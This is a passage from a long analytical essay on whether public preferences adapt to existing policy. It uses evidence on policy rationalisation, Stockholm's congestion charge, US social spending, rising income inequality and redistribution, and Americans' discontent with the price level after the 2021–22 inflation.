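The bottle study is weak evidence because its samples, reported in Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, were so small that it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. The smokers who answered again just before their ban did not change their reports, which suggests that the ban itself caused the change in the others' reports. But the others may have been reluctant to admit to something that had just become illegal, and the smoking study measured memories of smoking,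 not support for the law.

The inauguration study followed the same people over time, and Laurin registered the analysis in advance. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that attitudes improved within three days, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought Trump performed badly at the ceremony. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* adds that people were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. That ratio does not measure how far attitudes moved, and the improvement among people who viewed the presidency negatively may have been slight. The improvement appeared whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion, which suggests that learning does not explain it.

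Three days is too short to show a lasting change in P*. American opinion usually moves against the president's party over the following years, so an early rise in approval evidently does not prevent a later correction.

Laurin thinks people start to rationalise an expected event on the day it becomes part of the present. Slow trends usually have no such day. Rising inequality, for example, doesn't take effect on a particular date, so this research gives little reason to expect people to rationalise it. They might rationalise a trend made up of separate decisions, each with its own starting date.

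A larger project led by Armin Granulo also found that opposition fades once a policy is in place. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies* (2025) draws on existing surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 more, covering measures such as carbon taxes and vaccine mandates. Opposition was stronger before a policy began partly because people were thinking more about their own losses than about the benefits to society. Becker (2025), in a university press release about the research, explains that people facing a change concentrate on the change itself and can judge the new conditions more impartially once it is over. If so, the early opposition is the distorted view. Laurin's account instead treats the later approval as the distortion, though both accounts predict the same rise in the polls.

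### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave the inner city in January 2006. The charge started as a trial, which the small Green party had demanded in return for supporting the national government, and the city's mayor had promised voters that there would be no such thing. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. Leaving out those who did not know, the share who would vote yes was:

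| Survey | Stage of the policy | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge back permanently for a few months | 65% |
| 2010 | In place | 67% |
| 2011 | In place | 68% |

TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* reports that support had reached 72% by 2013. The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the wider county, but that difference is small compared with the overall rise.

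Seeing the charge work does not seem to fully explain why people came to support it. Traffic into and out of the charged area fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%, which was more than expected. More residents believed in the benefits once the trial started, but Eliasson judges the increase too small to explain a 19-point jump in support. Support rose by another 12 points between 2006 and 2007 while beliefs about congestion stayed the same. By 2011 those beliefs had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level, but support had not. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

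Support for the charge may have risen because people learned something else, such as how easily they could live with it. Before the trial, many expected crowded trains, technical failures and jams on the ring roads, but these problems did not occur. Eliasson accepts that relief may have contributed, but doubts that it could produce such a large and lasting rise in every group, including people who never paid. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

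Loss aversion could make the same driver oppose the charge before it starts and defend it afterwards. Suppose the charge costs 20 kronor and saves time worth 12, and losses count double. Before the charge exists, the driver weighs a loss that counts as 40 against a gain of 12 and votes no. Once the charge is normal, abolishing it would save 20 kronor but lose time that counts as 24, so the driver votes to keep it. The driver values money and time as before, and only the baseline has moved. A shift in the baseline, B, can therefore shift P*, even though the thermostat model has to treat the two as separate.

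This cannot be the full explanation, because support also rose among people without cars. Eliasson suggests that most residents had no settled view on how to share out road space, so they borrowed one from a more familiar subject. Someone who saw the charge as a tax would oppose it, while someone who saw it as an environmental measure would probably approve. After the trial began, positive articles rose from 3% to 42% of newspaper coverage, and all the political parties eventually accepted the charge. Some residents may have been following the press or their party rather than getting used to the charge.

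Gothenburg introduced its own congestion charge later, and Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) used two waves of surveys there to try to separate these causes. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, they conclude that status quo bias was the main reason attitudes changed. Changes in beliefs and related attitudes also contributed, but none of the shift came from benefits turning out larger than people had expected.

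Learning seems to matter more in other cases. Before Scotland banned smoking in bars, almost half of the bar workers surveyed in *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* thought the law would be bad for business, but fewer than 20% thought so afterwards. The share who thought the law unfair to smokers also fell, from nearly a third to 21%. The 28% who dropped out between the surveys may have included people who had lost their jobs, which would make bar workers' experience of the ban look better than it was. Still, bar workers could see whether customers came in, while Stockholm commuters could hardly observe what traffic would have been like without the charge.

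Some Stockholm residents also forgot that they had changed their minds about the charge. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about it that year, but when the 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13% said so. A survey that relies on people's memories of what they used to want, as the Austin survey on police funding did, will therefore probably underestimate how far P* has moved.

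People who had come to accept the charge could apparently still object to an increase. In 2013 politicians agreed to raise the charge substantially and add a toll on the city's western bypass. Support declined after the charges were revised, according to slides published by the International Transport Forum.

### Four decades of rising social spending

American social spending is a better test of whether preferences follow a slow trend than Stockholm's charge, which arrived overnight. Demand for more welfare spending has risen and fallen since the 1970s with no clear long-term trend, while spending has grown. If demand for more stays level while actual spending (P) climbs, the preferred level (P*) must have climbed about as far. Van Hauwaert and colleagues reach this conclusion for social spending in general. They build on a 2021 study by Wlezien and Soroka, which found that national income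 explains both the long-run trend in welfare preferences and the variation around it.

But people may also have got used to each new level of spending and come to regard it as the right one. The two explanations lead to different predictions if spending jumps by 20 points and stays there while national income stays flat. If P* depends on income, demand should remain 20 points lower for as long as income is flat. If P* follows spending with an adaptation time of five years, demand should be only about 7 points lower after five years and keep recovering.

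Real budgets rarely provide such a clean comparison. Between 1976 and 2019, national income and total social spending rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.95, so it is hard to tell whether the public wants more spending because it is richer or because it is used to more. Shorter-term changes favour the income explanation. Once spending is taken into account, people want more of it in good times and less in bad times, which habituation alone does not explain, though it could still play some part.

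Demand could also stay flat because voters misperceive policy. If they judge it by the president's party, as *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* argues, they won't notice a gradual rise in spending under both parties, so their demand won't change in response. *Beyond the Thermostat*, a working paper by the same team (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues), tests this idea on dozens of long-running sets of opinion polls. On 20 of 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, opinion moved on average away from the president's side, although only about half of those results were statistically significant. On ten issues where the parties seldom disagree, such as science funding, there was no reliable movement of this kind.

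But party labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that people also respond to spending itself. So at least some of the rise in P* is probably real.

The same research helps explain policy mood, the tendency of public demand in different areas to rise and fall together. National income, total social spending and the president's party together account for about half of the variation over time in demand for spending on education, health, welfare and the environment. People mostly responded to total spending across the four areas, not to the budget for each one, although there were signs that they responded separately to welfare spending. A single programme might therefore grow for years without objection if cuts elsewhere kept the total steady.

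Preferences can also change substantially without following policy. American attitudes to racial equality, women's equality and gay rights each shifted in one direction, by an average of about four to seven points a decade, whichever party was in power. Coggins and colleagues attribute these shifts partly to social movements and historical events. A researcher would need evidence that policy moved first to show that people were adapting to what was already in place.

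Abortion policy, by contrast, changed suddenly with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*. The Association for Psychological Science notes that support for abortion rights increased in the year after the ruling. Yet on Coggins and colleagues' measure, the liberal share of opinion stayed between 60% and 70% for decades. The ruling may have increased support, but it did not start a lasting trend.

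### When the meaning of "too much" changes

Demand can also change because people apply a word differently. Someone may keep saying that excessive pay gaps are wrong while counting fewer and fewer gaps as excessive.

The best-known experiments on this kind of change tested the opposite case, in which a problem becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half came from the blue end. For some students that share later fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose mix stayed the same did not change their answers.

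The same thing happened with harder judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics committee rejected more of the borderline ones. In the dot experiments, the students' category of blue widened even when they knew that blue dots would become less common, and even when the researchers asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who managed it best.

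In the experiment most relevant to a growing problem, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. Students then applied "blue" more narrowly, rejecting some dots they had earlier called blue. If people judge what is "excessive" in the same way, they will object to fewer moderate cases as extreme ones become more common. But the experiment had only 22 usable participants, and the researchers did not test what happens when threats or unethical proposals become more common.

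An experiment with 37 students tested whether the speed of the change matters. The share of blue dots fell in stages for one group and all at once for another. Both groups expanded what they counted as blue by about the same amount. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that standards shift only when change is gradual.

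Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues ran a similar experiment online, with results from 51 people. Without feedback, people called more of the dots blue as blue dots became rare, as in the original study. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer blue. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, also produced this reversal. However, people who did the version with feedback first did not widen the category when the feedback stopped.

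Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. With feedback, people learn that most of their mistakes now come from calling purple dots blue, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". The experiments tested only cases where blue dots became rarer, so they don't establish that feedback would make people stricter about a problem that is growing.

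Political judgements are closer to the version without feedback, since voters have no objective way to check whether a pay gap is excessive. A legal limit or a published definition might partly make up for this by fixing the boundary in advance. People could still decide that the limit was too strict, but they would have to argue for changing it.

### Telling learning, rationalisation and habituation apart

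A rise in approval after a policy starts fits all three explanations. They differ in when approval should rise and in what should happen if the policy works badly or ends:

| | Learning | Rationalisation | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When approval rises | After people see or hear about the effects | When the policy starts or becomes certain | Gradually, the longer people live with it |
| If the effects are bad | It falls | It still rises at first | It still rises, slowly |
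| If the policy ends for good | It mostly stays where it was | It drops quickly | It fades gradually |

Stockholm accidentally came close to running part of this test. The city switched its congestion charge off before the referendum in September 2006, so people voted when driving into the centre was free again. Even so, 53% of valid votes were for keeping the charge, the same share as in the April survey. If people had simply been rationalising whatever was in force, support should have fallen. But the charge had not been off for long, and voters may have expected it to return. No survey in Eliasson's series covers the rest of the year without the charge.

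A planned experiment could introduce a congestion charge in different districts on randomly chosen dates. Some districts would hear that it was permanent and others that the city might scrap it after a year. Researchers would ask the same residents every month what charge they would choose, what effect they thought the current one was having, and how likely it was to stay. If residents' preferred charge rose on the starting date only where they believed it was permanent, rationalisation would be the best explanation. If it rose only after they heard good news about traffic, they would probably be learning. A slow rise everywhere, with no change in beliefs, would suggest either habituation or status quo bias caused by loss aversion, which depends on people's baseline having moved.

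To find out whether slowness matters, the city would also have to vary the speed, introducing the full charge at once in some districts and in ten small steps in others. Researchers could then compare what residents wanted after equal periods at the full charge. If those who got there in steps preferred a higher charge, slow change would have moved P* further than sudden change did. None of the studies of real policies here made that comparison. The coloured-dot research did, and it found no difference.

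## Rising income inequality in the United States and the demand for redistribution

American income inequality has been rising for over forty years, slowly enough to test whether the public corrects gradual trends. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), the top 1% of households received 9% of income before taxes and means-tested benefits in 1979 and 18% in 2022, an average rise of about a fifth of a percentage point a year. The rise was uneven because the richest households get much of their income from investments, including profits on selling assets. Inequality fell in 2022, for example, after a record year for such profits. Anyone following the annual figures could easily miss the trend among these fluctuations, as with gradual warming.

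A standard economic theory predicts that voters will ask for more redistribution as income inequality rises, but there is little sign that Americans have done so. Bartels (2023), in an essay adapted from a 2016 book, wrote that inequality had gained "remarkably little traction" as a political issue. Even Bernie Sanders's campaign for the 2016 Democratic nomination had little effect on opinion about specific policies. Demand for welfare spending has shown no clear long-term trend.

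### How large the rise has been

If inequality has barely risen, the public has little to correct. Economists agree that the rich now report a much larger share of the income on tax returns. But tax returns cover only about 60% of national income. Researchers have to estimate who receives the rest, which includes profits that companies keep, the earnings of pension funds and income that people hide from the tax authorities.

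Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, assign much less of this missing income to the top 1% than Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment on the earlier paper, think they should. The two teams reach these estimates of the top 1%'s share of national income:

| Estimate | 1979 | 2019 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tax, Piketty and colleagues | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 points |
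| Before tax, Auten and Splinter | 9.4% | 13.8% | 4.4 points |
| After tax and transfers, Piketty and colleagues | 8.5% | 15.1% | 6.6 points |
| After tax and transfers, Auten and Splinter | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.4 points |

On pre-tax income, Piketty and colleagues disagree most with Auten and Splinter about partnerships, a form of business common in property, oil and law. A partnership that built a pipeline in 2019 could deduct the full cost from its taxable profit that year, although a pipeline lasts about forty years. Its real profit was therefore much higher than its taxable profit. Across all partnerships, this difference was negligible in 1980 but reached $411 billion in 2019, or 2.2% of national income. Piketty and colleagues assign 65% of it to the top 1%, based on who reports partnership profits and losses. Auten and Splinter assign the top 1% only 11%, because their method spreads most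 of the money among people who run businesses alone, such as ride-share drivers. This accounts for 1.1 of the 3.8 points between the two estimates of the pre-tax rise. Piketty and colleagues seem to have the better argument here, since the excess deductions came from partnerships.

Auten and Splinter have a stronger case for the early years. Before a major tax reform in 1986, rich people had strong reasons to leave profits inside companies, which kept those profits off their personal tax returns. Many businesses then switched to legal forms whose profits are reported on their owners' personal returns, so part of the apparent rise in top incomes came from a change in reporting. Marriage also declined mainly among people on low and middle incomes, which increased the total number of tax returns and therefore the number of high-income returns counted in the top 1%.

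The two sides also disagree about tax evasion. In a reply in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter objected that Piketty and colleagues attributed about half of all underreported business income to the top 1%, although an earlier study had attributed only 5% of underreporting to that group. But that study ranked people by reported income, so an owner who hid a million dollars and reported a loss would rank near the bottom. Piketty and colleagues add that the audits used for such estimates largely omitted partnerships. By their calculation, evasion explains only 5% of the difference between the two sides' pre-tax trends.

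Some of the disagreement over after-tax inequality is about definitions. Auten and Splinter treat half of public spending on things like defence, police and roads as income that everybody receives equally, worth about $4,500 a person in 2019. Piketty and colleagues divide it in proportion to income, so it does not affect inequality. Whichever method is better, people don't receive the $4,500 as cash, so it probably does little to make the country look more equal to voters.

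*Measuring Income Inequality* reviews the dispute without trying to settle it. The Congressional Budget Office, which is on neither side, finds that inequality rose whether income is measured before or after taxes and transfers. The public therefore had a rise in inequality to object to, although it was small by Auten and Splinter's after-tax figures.

### The Meltzer–Richard prediction

In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out a theory of why voters should respond to rising inequality by demanding more redistribution. In their model, the government taxes everybody's income at the same rate and divides the money equally. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay, but they still don't want a rate of 100%, because high taxes discourage work and leave less to share. The voter in the middle of the income distribution, who decides the election, has a below-average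 income because a few very large incomes pull the average up.

A simplified version shows how inequality affects the rate this voter wants. Let y be the voter's income, M the average income, t the tax rate and c the cost of taxation to the economy. The voter ends up with:

(1 − t)y + tM − ½ct²M

The first term is what the voter keeps, the second is the equal payment, and the third is the loss from discouraging work. The best rate for the voter is:

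t* = (1 − y/M) / c

Suppose the voter earns 80% of the average and c is 1, so the preferred tax rate is 20%. If the top 1%'s share doubles from 9% to 18% and everyone else's share shrinks in proportion, the voter's income falls to about 72% of the average and the preferred rate rises to 28%. With Auten and Splinter's pre-tax figures, the rate rises only to 24%. Demand for redistribution is therefore predicted to rise under both measures, but half as much under theirs.

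Surveys could miss even the larger change, because most record only R, the demand for more or less redistribution. If actual redistribution also rose from 20 to 28, R would stay at zero.

Redistribution has increased to some extent. Auten and Splinter report that government transfers grew from 5% to 16% of national income between 1960 and 2019. The Congressional Budget Office finds that taxes and transfers reduce inequality more than they did four decades ago. For the poorest fifth of households, the value of Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, and its counterpart for children rose from 9% of other income in 1979 to 48% in 2022. Average federal tax rates fell for every income group, but most for the poorest fifth.

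Some of the demand for redistribution may therefore be missing because the government had already met it. But Medicaid also grows when medical care becomes more expensive, so its growth does not prove that politicians were responding to inequality. The correction was also incomplete, since inequality after taxes and transfers still rose.

### Did inequality make Americans more conservative?

Kelly and Enns (2010), in *Inequality and the Dynamics of Public Opinion*, reported that when inequality rose, the public's policy mood became more conservative and opposition to welfare grew. They used a yearly measure of mood, from liberal to conservative. The study covered 1952 to 2006 and also used a separate measure of support for welfare, according to a summary in Club Troppo's *The self vindication of privilige* (2010). The pattern held for both rich and poor, according to *UT professor finds economic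 inequality is self-reinforcing* (2010), a press release from Kelly's university.

A thermostat that worked this way would turn up the heat as the room got hotter. Politicians who followed public opinion would then let inequality grow further, even if they listened to rich and poor equally.

The finding depends on a general error correction model, which relates each year's change in mood to the previous year's mood, that year's change in inequality and the previous year's level of inequality. This lets researchers estimate both an immediate effect and one that builds up over years. But inequality and mood both change slowly, and two series that drift for unrelated reasons can appear connected. Ordinary significance tests may not detect the error.

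The political scientists Grant and Lebo criticised the use of this model in five prominent articles, including Kelly and Enns's, and recommended another method. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) replied that the critics had misunderstood the model, and that the 2010 article's methods and findings were sound. Even if they are right about the statistics, American inequality has had only one long rise since the 1950s, so anything else that changed over the same decades, such as party politics or the size of the welfare state, could also explain the findings.

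Kelly has since described a weaker pattern. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Why rising inequality doesn't stimulate political action*, he said there was no strong evidence that the public responds consistently to rising inequality in either direction, except that poor people seemed to become less supportive of redistribution. The safest reading is that inequality did not produce the extra demand that Meltzer and Richard's model predicts, though it is much less certain whether it reduced demand.

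### Learning about larger gaps

If people adapt to inequality, their idea of a fair pay gap should grow with the actual gap, so P* would follow P in the thermostat model. Trump (2017) tested this with four experiments in *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences*. Three showed that experiencing inequality, or being told about inequality in their country, could change which income differences people considered legitimate. People who thought differences were large accepted larger ones. The fourth showed that system justification, the motive to defend existing arrangements, was one of the causes. Trump concluded that researchers could expect the public to adapt to inequality rather than demand more redistribution.

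That conclusion requires people to adapt almost completely. Suppose a voter believes that chief executives earn 30 times as much as their workers and thinks 10 times would be fair. The voter then learns that the real figure is 300 and decides that 50 would be fair. The ratio the voter considers fair has grown fivefold, but the excess they object to has grown from 20 to 250 times a worker's pay. For demand to stay flat, P* would have to rise about as much as people think P has risen.

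The pay figure people hear may also influence what they call fair. Someone told that an executive earns 300 times a worker's pay may start from that figure and adjust downwards, without a firm view of what is fair. System justification cannot be the only process involved, and Trump's article allows for others.

A later experiment asked whether news of rising inequality makes people defend the system more strongly. For Trump and White (2018), in *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*, 1,020 Americans saw a graph of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 1968 to 2010. Everyone saw the same accurate data. For half of them the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, so the line looked fairly flat, and for the others a shortened axis made it climb steeply. Participants then answered one of three sets of questions, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1:

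| What the questions measured | Effect of the steeper graph | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that American society is fair | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Confidence in institutions such as Congress and banks | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Belief that the economic system is fair | −0.02 | 0.07 |

None of the scores rose, and if anything, people who saw the steeper line defended the system slightly less. Two smaller studies also found no increase. The main experiment was large enough to detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations, so it probably did not miss a big effect. The theory also predicts that poor people will defend the system most, because injustice is hardest for them to live with, but the main experiment found no consistent pattern by income.

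The two sets of results can both be right, because someone may think American society is less fair than before and also name a larger pay gap as acceptable. Trump was more cautious in a 2020 review, *When and why is economic inequality seen as fair*, than in 2017. The review cited recent evidence suggesting that growing inequality does not directly change whether people find it fair. Growing inequality may still weaken their belief that success depends on merit, which would make inequality harder to justify.

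All these experiments changed what people knew within a single session. They can show how people react to news about inequality, but living with inequality for thirty years might affect people differently.

### Growing up with inequality

Roth and Wohlfart, in *Experienced Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), come closer to testing slow adaptation. They used several large, nationally representative surveys to compare people who had lived through different levels of inequality. Those who had experienced more inequality favoured redistribution less and were less likely to support left-wing parties. Roth and Wohlfart controlled for income, demographics, experience of unemployment and the current state of the economy.

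They were also less likely to call the existing distribution of income unfair, which Roth and Wohlfart think explains the lower support for redistribution. The effect did not seem to come from how people ranked their own incomes, from assuming that the country was like their own surroundings, or from distrust of the political system. If this explanation is right, P* moved as well as the baseline, B. People who had got used to the present inequality but still wanted a more equal society should have kept calling the distribution unfair in surveys.

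Roth and Wohlfart could not, however, assign people to grow up with different levels of inequality. Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so researchers cannot hold two of these constant and vary the third. Americans born in 1990 have lived through more inequality than those born in 1950, but they also grew up with different schools, parties and news media. Comparing countries where inequality rose at different times can reduce this problem, though those countries also differ in other ways.

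The result resembles generational amnesia about fish and birds, but learning about the past might not reverse it. Young people who have never seen an oyster reef may want one once they hear about it, whereas the people in Roth and Wohlfart's surveys seem to have developed a different idea of what is fair. The process has also had time to spread. An American who was 18 in 1979 was 61 in 2022, so by then most adults had spent their whole adult lives in a period of rising inequality.

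### Ignorance, distrust and a preference for opportunity

People cannot object to a rise in inequality they don't know about. Trump and White note that most Americans learn about inequality from the media rather than from direct experience. Their experiment also shows how uncertain people's impressions are. Among those who saw the flatter graph, 40% agreed that inequality had increased dramatically, compared with 66% of those who saw the steeper one. In the flatter-graph group, 38% also agreed that the share of the very rich had not changed much.

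Correcting these beliefs had little effect on average, but that average includes many people whose beliefs did not change. If the whole effect on belief in a fair society came from the extra 26% whom the steeper graph convinced, their scores fell by about 0.12, a substantial drop on a scale from 0 to 1. This calculation is fragile, since only one of the three measures showed a significant effect and none covered taxes or benefits. Still, misperception could matter more than the average suggests.

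Other people may know about inequality and dislike it, but doubt that the government would spend extra taxes well. This distrust could easily explain why Americans want less redistribution than their incomes imply. It explains less well why demand failed to grow, because a constant level of distrust would lower demand by the same amount every year, so distrust would have to rise along with inequality. Inequality does not seem to cause such a rise, since the steeper graph did not significantly reduce confidence in institutions, and Roth and Wohlfart found no sign that distrust explained their result.

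Researchers may also be asking about the wrong remedy. McCall and Kenworthy (2009) argue that researchers have relied on too few ideas about how Americans see inequality, such as the claim that they don't care much about it. Americans may object to large gaps and still prefer better schools and fairer chances to cash transfers. They would then express their discontent as demand for education spending, and a researcher looking only at welfare would miss it. Trump's suggestion that inequality weakens belief in merit fits this account, since people who think the economy is unfair may want to make opportunities fairer before redistributing income.

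Flat averages could also hide groups that moved in opposite directions. If half the public wanted ten points more redistribution and the other half ten points less, the average would not change. Kelly and Enns found that rich and poor moved the same way, which is evidence against a division by income. Divisions by age, race or party are still possible, and would be hard to explain with any theory in which everyone gets used to the same trend.

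### How much adaptation explains

Adaptation probably explains part of the weak demand for redistribution, mainly through a shift in how much inequality people want. Kris-Stella Trump's experiments show that people's ideas of a fair income gap can change, and Roth and Wohlfart's surveys suggest that long experience of inequality makes people more accepting of it. Neither shows that these changes are large enough to keep demand flat. A shift in what people consider normal is harder to assess, because none of these studies asked about that separately from the level of inequality people want.

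Misperception is at least as plausible an explanation, given how easily the choice of axis changed people's view of the trend. People who dislike inequality but see no policy that would fix it are also likely to do nothing. Rising inequality may even make inaction more common. *Income Inequality and Social Preferences for Redistribution and Compensation Differentials* notes that the forces behind it can also weaken trade unions, one of the few organisations through which workers press for higher pay. Those workers would be less able to respond, which is closer to the condition of Heinzmann's stupefied frogs than to a failure to notice the heat. Redistribution did grow, however, so the case is only partly a failure.

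Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same people every year what share of income they think the top 1% receives, what share seems normal, what share would be fair, and whether the issue affects how they vote. If the share they consider fair rose as fast as the share they perceive, adaptation could account for the flat demand for redistribution. If the fair share stayed the same while perceived inequality rose and votes did not change, inaction would be the better explanation.

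Such a survey would still not show whether slowness matters, because inequality in the United States has risen only slowly. In several formerly communist countries, inequality grew within a few years after 1989, so people had much less time to get used to each step. A fair test would compare Americans with people in those countries after similar increases in inequality, the same number of years after the increase ended. If slow change escapes correction more easily, the Americans should regard the new gaps as fairer, though researchers would somehow have to allow for everything else that changed when communism fell.

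## Why prices still seemed too high after inflation fell

American consumer prices have risen both slowly and fast, which allows a comparison between slow and fast change that American inequality does not. Prices roughly doubled between 1990 and 2019, rising a little over 2% a year. They jumped in 2021 and 2022, and Americans were still complaining about them in late 2026.

To make sense of the complaints, it helps to separate the price level, which is what things cost, from inflation, which is how fast that level is rising. Suppose a basket of food, fuel and housing cost $100 in December 2020. If its cost followed the official consumer price index, it changed like this:

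| December | Inflation over the year | Cost of the basket | Cost if prices had risen 2% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4% | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 2021 | 7.0% | $107 | $102 | $5 |
| 2022 | 6.5% | $114 | $104 | $10 |
| 2023 | 3.4% | $118 | $106 | $12 |
| 2024 | 2.9% | $121 | $108 | $13 |

Inflation more than halved between 2022 and 2024, but the price of the basket still rose by $7. The 12-month rate peaked at about 9% in mid-2022. It was 3.7% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). The official five-year figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026) leaves out the first ten months of 2021, when part of the price increase took place.

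### What Americans said about prices

The University of Michigan's monthly index of consumer sentiment combines people's views of current conditions with their expectations. It fell to 50 in June 2022, a record low at the time (The Spokesman-Review). It recovered as inflation came down, and by March 2024 it was at its highest in almost three years (Summers, Bolhuis and Cramer 2024, *The True Cost of Living*). It then fell again, to 44.8 in the spring of 2026, the lowest reading in the period since 1980, and was at 48 in October (Brown 2026, *Consumer sentiment shows cost-of-living frustration*). The preliminary figure for December was 55.7, which Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) describes as still fairly low, even after correcting for a known bias in the survey.

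In September 2026, 55% of U.S. consumers surveyed cited high prices as a drag on their personal finances, up from 44% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. consumer sentiment sinks amid high prices* (2026).

The 2026 figures are poor evidence about memories of 2020, though, because people had new reasons to complain. War with Iran had pushed up energy prices, and unprompted comments about tariffs rose from 24% in July to 35% in September. The years from 2023 to 2025 are better evidence. Inflation was around 3%, yet the share blaming high prices stayed above 40%, a level the survey had otherwise recorded mainly during the inflation of the 1970s and around 1980.

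### Why people dislike inflation

*Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (Stantcheva, 2024) reports two surveys of Americans from December 2023 and January 2024, when inflation had already fallen to 3.4%. One survey had 1,500 respondents and used fixed questions, and the other had 504 and used open questions. Respondents' main complaint was that inflation made them poorer. Almost three quarters thought their purchasing power had fallen, and 81% thought prices rose faster than wages. When they saw higher prices in a shop, 43% often felt a little angry and another 44% sometimes did.

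People did not seem to think of their raises as making up for higher prices. About half of the respondents had received a raise, and 20% of the whole sample attributed it mainly to their own performance, compared with 9% who attributed it mainly to inflation. A worker whose pay and costs both rise by 7% may therefore feel that inflation took away a raise they had earned.

In another survey, conducted from March to May 2024, Americans considered inflation worse than unemployment and saw nothing good in it (NBER, *Public Beliefs about Inflation*). Many respondents also believed that higher interest rates raise inflation, and some wanted rate cuts as a remedy (Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva, 2024, *People's Understanding of Inflation*). Economists call the belief about interest rates a misconception, but it is easier to understand if people count their loan payments as part of the cost of living.

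Some of the anger may have come from overestimating inflation. The median respondent in Stantcheva's larger survey thought inflation over the past year had been 5%. In a table from the Federal Reserve (2024), the median estimate was 10% in late 2022 and still 6.4% a year later. But an old baseline could produce this error. At the end of 2023, prices were 3.4% higher than one year before and about 10% higher than two years before, so anyone who unknowingly compared them with prices from more than a year earlier would overstate annual inflation.

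Taubinsky, Butera and colleagues (2026) used Danish survey answers linked to official income data and found that people recalled higher inflation when their own incomes had done badly.

### An old price or an expected one

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Daniel Posthumus tested whether the price level explains people's gloom about the economy. In *The way we were*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR in May 2026, they predicted sentiment from inflation, unemployment, share prices and consumer spending. The predictions worked well from 1990 to 2019, but from 2021–22 onwards people felt far worse than the model predicted.

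Bernstein and Posthumus then added the gap between actual prices and the level they would have reached at their 2014–2019 growth rate, similar to the last column of the table above, and the model no longer left any gloom unexplained. People in 2024 and 2025 felt somewhat better than the new model predicted, which could mean that they had begun to get used to the higher prices. The model does not account for this, because its trend line keeps rising at the 2014–2019 rate.

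The data journalist G. Elliott Morris independently reached a similar result in *It's the prices, stupid* (2026). A standard model missed monthly sentiment after 2020 by an average of 20 points. The error fell to 5.8 points in a model that included the excess price level, a better inflation measure, petrol prices and the tone of economic news. Replacing the excess price level with the share of people who said high prices were hurting their finances reduced the error to 4.7 points. This last result should be given less weight because the sentiment index partly measures how people view their own finances.

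The economist Paul Krugman, in *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes*, was not fully convinced that memories of lower prices explained the discontent. He pointed out that the evidence came from a single episode, and that much else changed with the pandemic. He had forgotten the old prices himself and thought other people should have too by then, yet the mood had worsened. Ronald Reagan's first term also had almost the same record on prices as Biden's presidency, with inflation falling and prices still rising, but Reagan won re-election by celebrating the economy.

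Bernstein and Posthumus had noticed the same difficulty. In 1979–80, when inflation peaked at 14.6%, their standard model predicted sentiment well, and adding the excess price level made its predictions slightly worse. They suspect that the recent jump was more upsetting because it followed decades of low inflation. Morris builds this idea into a later model in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck* (2026) by dividing excess prices by average inflation over the previous ten years. An excess of 10% after a decade of 2% inflation counts twice as much as an excess of 15% after a decade of 6%.

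That adjustment cuts the typical error for recent years from 21.4 points to 8.7. The error for the 1970s barely changes, from 9.7 to 9.6, so the adjustment does no harm in an inflationary period but shows little sign of helping. Better support comes from a study by Derek Epp and Christopher Wlezien, whose thermostat model began this subject. Morris reports that they found a bad economic shock lowers sentiment by 13 points after good times, but by only 8 after bad times.

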